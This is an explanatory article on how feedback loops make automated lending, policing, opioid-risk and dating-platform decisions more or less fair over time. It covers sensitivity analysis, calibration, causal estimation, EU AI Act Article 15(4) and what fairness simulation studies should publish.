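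The developers applied the tool to three cases. The lending case compares a lender that maximises profit with one bound by equal opportunity. The opioid case concerns risk scores that US doctors see before they prescribe strong painkillers. A patient who receives too little medicine may visit more doctors, which raises the score further. The policing case builds on the simulation by Akpinar and colleagues, adding the effect of patrols on which crimes the police discover.

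| | Lending | Opioid risk | Policing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations | 768 | 168 | 105 |
| Runs | 6,844 | 1,780 | 2,304 |
| Unfairness measure | gap in approval rates between Black and White applicants | gap in average risk score between men and women | differences between districts in predicted hot spots |
| Largest influence (η²) | lender's objective, 76.5% | type of prediction model, 96.8% | share of crimes discovered outside hot spots, 68.9% |
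| Second largest (η²) | weight the bank gives to a default, 8.7% | prediction model combined with the effect of prescriptions, 1.0% | share of crimes discovered in hot spots, 4.6% |
| Variation the regression explains | 97.0% | 99.5% | 73.8% |

Unfairness grew in all three cases. Between the first and last steps, the average gap in opioid risk scores rose from 0.25% to 2.86%, and the policing measure rose from 0.7% to 21.5%.

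The lending case shows why the third step involves varying assumptions in combination. The weight the bank gave to a default had a moderate effect on unfairness under equal opportunity but almost none under profit-seeking. Varying the weight only for a profit-seeking lender would have made it seem unimportant.

The lender's objective mattered most because unfairness grew less under profit-seeking than under equal opportunity. However, the score measures only the increase in unfairness since the first step. A lender whose approval gap stays at 30 percentage points scores 0, while one whose gap grows from 2 points to 6 scores 4. The lender with the worse score may therefore be the fairer one.

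A ranking also depends on how widely the researcher varies each parameter. If the effect is linear, doubling a parameter's range quadruples the variance it causes in the output. In the policing case, the discovery rate ranged from 20% to 50% outside hot spots, but only from 80% to 100% inside them. The published coefficients imply that a one-point change outside hot spots had about 2.7 times the effect of a one-point change inside them, so the wider range explains only part of the difference in influence.

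The analysis of the policing case varied only parameters that the developers classed as facts about the world. It held fixed the forecasting method and the number of hot spots, which a police force chooses, so it couldn't rank them. The most influential parameter is also partly under police control, since a force can send more officers outside the hot spots, as the developers suggest.

Testing every combination can be slow, and the policing case took about 119 hours. The tool can instead use a *covering array*, a smaller set of combinations in which every pair of values appears at least once. Ten yes-or-no parameters have 1,024 combinations, but 12 are enough to cover every pair. In the lending case, a covering array of 33 combinations cut the time from 2.3 hours to 6 minutes and produced a very similar ranking.

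The developers found their results consistent with those of earlier models, including the models of Liu and colleagues and Ensign and colleagues. They did not compare their results with real outcomes because they consider doing so extremely difficult and ethically questionable. Since the lending case takes its dynamics from earlier lending models, the agreement is better evidence that the code works than that the dynamics are realistic.

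### How six choices can reverse one result

Six choices are especially likely to reverse a conclusion: the response rule, the penalty for a bad decision, the starting gap between groups, the time horizon, the random seed and who can leave. A small model presented at the ESANN conference on neural networks shows the effect of the first five.

Paaßen, Bunge and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic fairness*, describe an institution that chooses 50 people from a protected group of 100 and another group of 200. The 50 people with the highest scores will succeed, and the institution identifies them perfectly. Because it makes no mistakes, it satisfies almost every common fairness measure except demographic parity. Each group's average score then changes by

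next average = (1 − α) × average + β × share accepted

where α, here 0.5, is the share of the score that people lose at each step, and β, here 5, is the benefit of acceptance.

Suppose the averages start at 1.0 in the protected group and 2.0 in the other. The model assumes exponentially distributed scores, so the institution accepts about 5 people from the protected group and 45 from the other. The averages become 0.75 and 2.12, and the protected group gets fewer places in the next round. In the long run its average falls to zero and it gets no places.

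Demographic parity gives both groups an acceptance rate of one-sixth. The gap then halves at every step, and both averages settle at 1.67. Once the groups are equal, selecting the best people from each group also selects the best people overall, so the institution is perfectly accurate again.

This happens because each acceptance raises the group's average by the same amount, whether or not the accepted person succeeds. Under parity, the institution first accepts about 17 people from the protected group, of whom only 5 are among the top 50. The other 12 fail, but in the model each of them raises the group's average as much as each of the 5 who succeed. The table shows the first step under other response rules.

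| After one step | Protected group | Other group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.75 | 2.12 | 1.37 |
| Parity, a failure helps as much as a success | 1.33 | 1.83 | 0.50 |
| Parity, a failure has no effect | 0.75 | 1.83 | 1.08 |
| Parity, a failure harms as much as a success helps | 0.17 | 1.83 | 1.66 |

The conclusion reverses once a failure sets the group back more than half as far as a success moves it forward. Parity then leaves a wider gap after one step than no constraint does. The size of that setback is also one of the main differences between Liu and colleagues' lending model and Eutopia.

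The starting gap matters because, without a constraint, equal groups stay equal while a slight difference grows. Near the resting level of 1.67, the equations imply that a small gap changes at each step by a factor of

1 + α × (ln(1/P) − 1)

where P is the number of places divided by the number of people. With places for one-sixth of people, the factor is 1.40. A gap of 0.01 grows to only 0.05 after five steps, but reaches 0.28 after ten and 2.5 in the long run. A study with a horizon of five steps could easily miss it.

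The factor is above 1 only if there are places for fewer than 37% of people. With places for 40%, a small gap shrinks by about 4% per step, although a large one can still end in exclusion. Scarcity is therefore another assumption behind the vicious cycle, and Paaßen and colleagues assume in their appendix that acceptance is rare. They also say that their model may not be realistic and shows only that such situations can exist.

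The published model uses expected numbers, so the random seed has no effect. If the model simulated individuals, chance would create a small gap even between equal groups. The seed would then often determine which group lost all its places, so an average over many seeds would not describe any of the runs.

In the published model, no one can leave. Creager, Madras and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems*, describe a model by Hashimoto and colleagues in which people are more likely to leave after a classifier gets them wrong. The group with more errors shrinks, which can improve overall accuracy. Suppose a classifier is right for 95% of 900 people in one group and 60% of 100 people in another, for an overall accuracy of 91.5%. If the second group shrinks to 20 people and its accuracy falls to 50%, overall accuracy rises to 94.0%. If a study reported only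 overall accuracy, this would look like an improvement even though 80 people had left.

### Why matching the data isn't enough

Calibration means setting a model's parameters so that its output matches observed data. The researcher chooses facts that the model should reproduce, such as the default rate, tries many parameter values and keeps those that come close. Validation then compares the model's output with data not used in calibration. This second test is needed because a model with enough adjustable parameters can match almost any single dataset.

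A model that matches the data perfectly may not have the right response rule. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, the bank refuses 600 of them, and 700 of the same 1,000 people apply again the following year. In one model, half of the refused applicants stop applying and everyone else reapplies. In another, 30% of all applicants stop applying, whatever the bank decided. Both models produce the observed 700 repeat applicants.

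| | Refused applicants give up | Anyone may stop |
|---|---|---|
| Return if the bank refuses 600 | 700 | 700 |
| Approved applicants among them | 400 | 280 |
| Refused applicants among them | 300 | 420 |
| Return if the bank refuses only 200 | 900 | 700 |

Both models fit the total, but they predict different effects from more generous lending. Counting approved and refused applicants separately would show which model fits better. The leg-up and lack-of-motivation examples have the same problem, because the qualified share of group B stays at 40% in both until the lender changes its rule.

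### Setting parameters from evidence

Researchers can also take individual parameters from earlier studies. Ionescu, Hannák and Joseph (2021) did this in *An Agent-based Model to Evaluate Interventions on Online Dating Platforms to Decrease Racial Homogamy*. Racial homogamy is the tendency to form long-term relationships with people of one's own race. The model starts with 300 users of a dating site and adds four at each step, with a step representing about a day. Users search, exchange messages and meet offline, and they leave when they find a long-term partner or run out of patience.

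| Basis for the value | Examples |
|---|---|
| Earlier research | couples dating offline meet about once a week; users view at most 30 profiles or messages per session; they disclose each trait on their profile with a probability of 50% |
| No cited source, held fixed | preferences shift by 2% after an interaction; users leave after 20 failed relationships |
| Varied in the experiment | society's bias towards same-race relationships; the influence of social norms on preferences; patience with unsuccessful searches |

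Ionescu and colleagues first tested a range of values for every parameter, then fixed those that didn't appear to have significant effects. They varied the others one at a time under every intervention, keeping the rest at default values. With 20 random seeds per scenario, this came to 3,000 runs. The design shows how each assumption changes the effect of an intervention, but not how two assumptions about society jointly change it.

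When the simulated site stopped users from filtering by race, the interracial share of long-term relationships rose from 10.5% to 18.3%. Because the total number of long-term relationships fell by almost 20%, the number of interracial ones rose by only about 40%, compared with a 74% rise in their share. The intervention worked less well when race was strongly correlated with other traits, which users could still filter by.

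Across all the simulated societies, it raised the interracial share by an average of 7.65 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 7.43 to 7.88. Ionescu and colleagues warn that running more simulations can make such an interval as narrow as one likes. The interval measures only random variation between runs and leaves out uncertainty about the assumptions.

Realistic inputs can still produce unrealistic output if the rules connecting them are wrong. A further test would compare the simulated share of interracial relationships with real figures, ideally from before and after a site removed its race filter.

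### Estimating the effect of a new rule from old records

A bank sees repayment only for people it approved under its old rule. If it never lent to anyone with a score below 620, it can predict how those people would repay only by extrapolating from borrowers with higher scores. In some cases, researchers can still estimate the effect of a new rule without a complete simulator.

Creager and colleagues do this with a *causal graph*, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. In their lending graph, a person's group affects their credit score, and both affect the bank's decision and whether the person would repay. To study a new lending rule, the researcher replaces only the rule that produces the decision. The researcher needs to know which arrows exist, but not how strong each effect is.

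The estimate depends on three assumptions:

- The recorded variables include everything that affects both the bank's decision and repayment. This fails if loan officers also judged applicants in ways that the bank didn't record.
- Every kind of applicant had some chance of approval and some chance of refusal under the old rule. Creager and colleagues call this *overlap*.
- A loan has the same effect on a given person whether the old rule or the new one grants it.

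If they hold, the researcher can use a *doubly robust* estimator. It starts with an ordinary prediction of the result for each applicant and then corrects it using the cases in which the old decision agrees with the new rule:

estimate = average of [prediction + match × (actual result − prediction) / p]

Here match is 1 if the two decisions agree and 0 if they don't, and p is the chance of agreement for that kind of applicant. The estimator is "doubly" robust because, with enough data, it is accurate if either the predictions or the values of p are right.

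Suppose 1,000 applicants have a score of 600, and the old rule approved 10% of them at random. A regression predicts a profit of 0.2 units per loan, but the 100 loans lost an average of 0.5, a difference of −0.7. If the new rule approves everyone with this score, each of the 100 loans counts ten times, and the corrected estimate is 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5. In this case the correction removes all of the regression's error. If the old rule had approved only 1%, each loan would count 100 times and the estimate would be much noisier.

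Creager and colleagues tested the doubly robust method on artificial records from Liu and colleagues' lending model. It estimated the bank's profit more accurately than regression alone in both groups. Regression did worst at low cut-offs, where the old rule had approved few people. Cut-offs chosen with the doubly robust method also balanced profit and equal opportunity better than those chosen with regression.

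These records were unusually favourable. In a shorter case study, also titled *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2020), the old rule had a cut-off of 620, and the researchers reversed 10% of its decisions at random to create overlap. A real bank with a strict cut-off doesn't reverse decisions this way, so the estimator has no loans to reweight. The researchers also generated the data from the same graph they used for the analysis, so the test cannot show whether the graph is right for real borrowers.

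The estimator covers only one round of lending, so Creager and colleagues returned to simulation for longer periods and tested the effect of wrong assumptions about repayment. In one test, the bank used the same repayment probabilities for both racial groups when it set its cut-offs, although the true probabilities differed. In the other, borrowers repaid according to the shared probabilities. Errors in the bank's profit stayed small over several rounds, but errors in the groups' average score changes were larger, especially in the second test. A model can therefore match a bank's profits well and still be wrong about how the bank's lending affects each group.

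Drawing a graph can also reveal decisions that a model treats as fixed, such as how a credit bureau sets credit scores. Creager and colleagues simulated a bureau that raised every score below 600 to 600, which made applicants from the protected group more likely to receive loans. When the bank's cut-off for that group was below 600, the group's average outcome got worse, because the bank lent to people who were unlikely to repay.

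### The EU rule on feedback loops

The EU's AI Act will soon require developers of some automated decision tools to deal with feedback loops. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, Article 15(4) applies to high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into service. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's future input, and must address any such loop with "appropriate mitigation measures".

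The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the current dates. The requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring, recruitment and some law-enforcement tools. It applies from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under certain EU safety laws. A system in use before the relevant date must comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

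The feedback rule in Article 15(4) leaves out systems that don't keep learning. Even if a bank never retrains its model, it can harm a group by repeatedly lending to members who can't repay. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (2025)* lists feedback loops among the causes of distribution shift, meaning a change in the data a model receives. Article 15(4) also requires high-risk systems to be resilient to errors and inconsistencies in their environment. This more general requirement might cover a fixed model caught in a feedback loop.

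The article doesn't specify a fairness measure or a test. Technical standards could supply these, but the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, has been published. Developers could use a simulation to compare mitigation measures before launch, but a regulator would need access to the assumptions and the individual runs to judge the results.

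### What a study should publish

Volker Grimm and other ecologists introduced the ODD (overview, design concepts and details) protocol in 2006 as a standard format for describing agent-based models. The current version has seven elements.

| ODD element | What to state in a fairness study |
|---|---|
| Purpose and patterns | the question, and the real patterns the model should reproduce |
| Entities, state variables and scales | who the simulated people and institutions are, what each carries between rounds, and how long a step lasts |
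| Process overview and scheduling | the order of events in a step, such as whether people respond before the lender retrains |
| Design concepts | what people can observe, whether they learn from others, and where chance enters |
| Initialization | group sizes and the starting gap |
| Input data | outside data that drive the model during a run, such as wages |
| Submodels | the full response rule, with every equation and parameter value |

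A study with a learner needs another entry describing what the learner observes, its possible actions, its reward, the discount factor and the training algorithm. The entry should also state the exact fairness constraint, including whom it covers and over what period. Even small omissions matter, such as the absolute value missing from one description of Cruz Cortés and Ghosh's reward.

Each parameter value should come with its source or a note that the researcher assumed it, as in the dating study. The results should include the reversal points, a comparison with simple decision rules, and each group's outcomes as well as the gap between groups. They should also show how many people left and whether the fairness measure still counts them.

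A paper should come with its code, as *FairSense* and the dating study do. The most useful addition is a table with one row per run that lists the random seed, the parameter values and the final outcome for each group. Readers can use it to apply a different fairness measure, find lopsided runs, like those in Eutopia, that an average would hide, or check whether two methods differ by more than chance.
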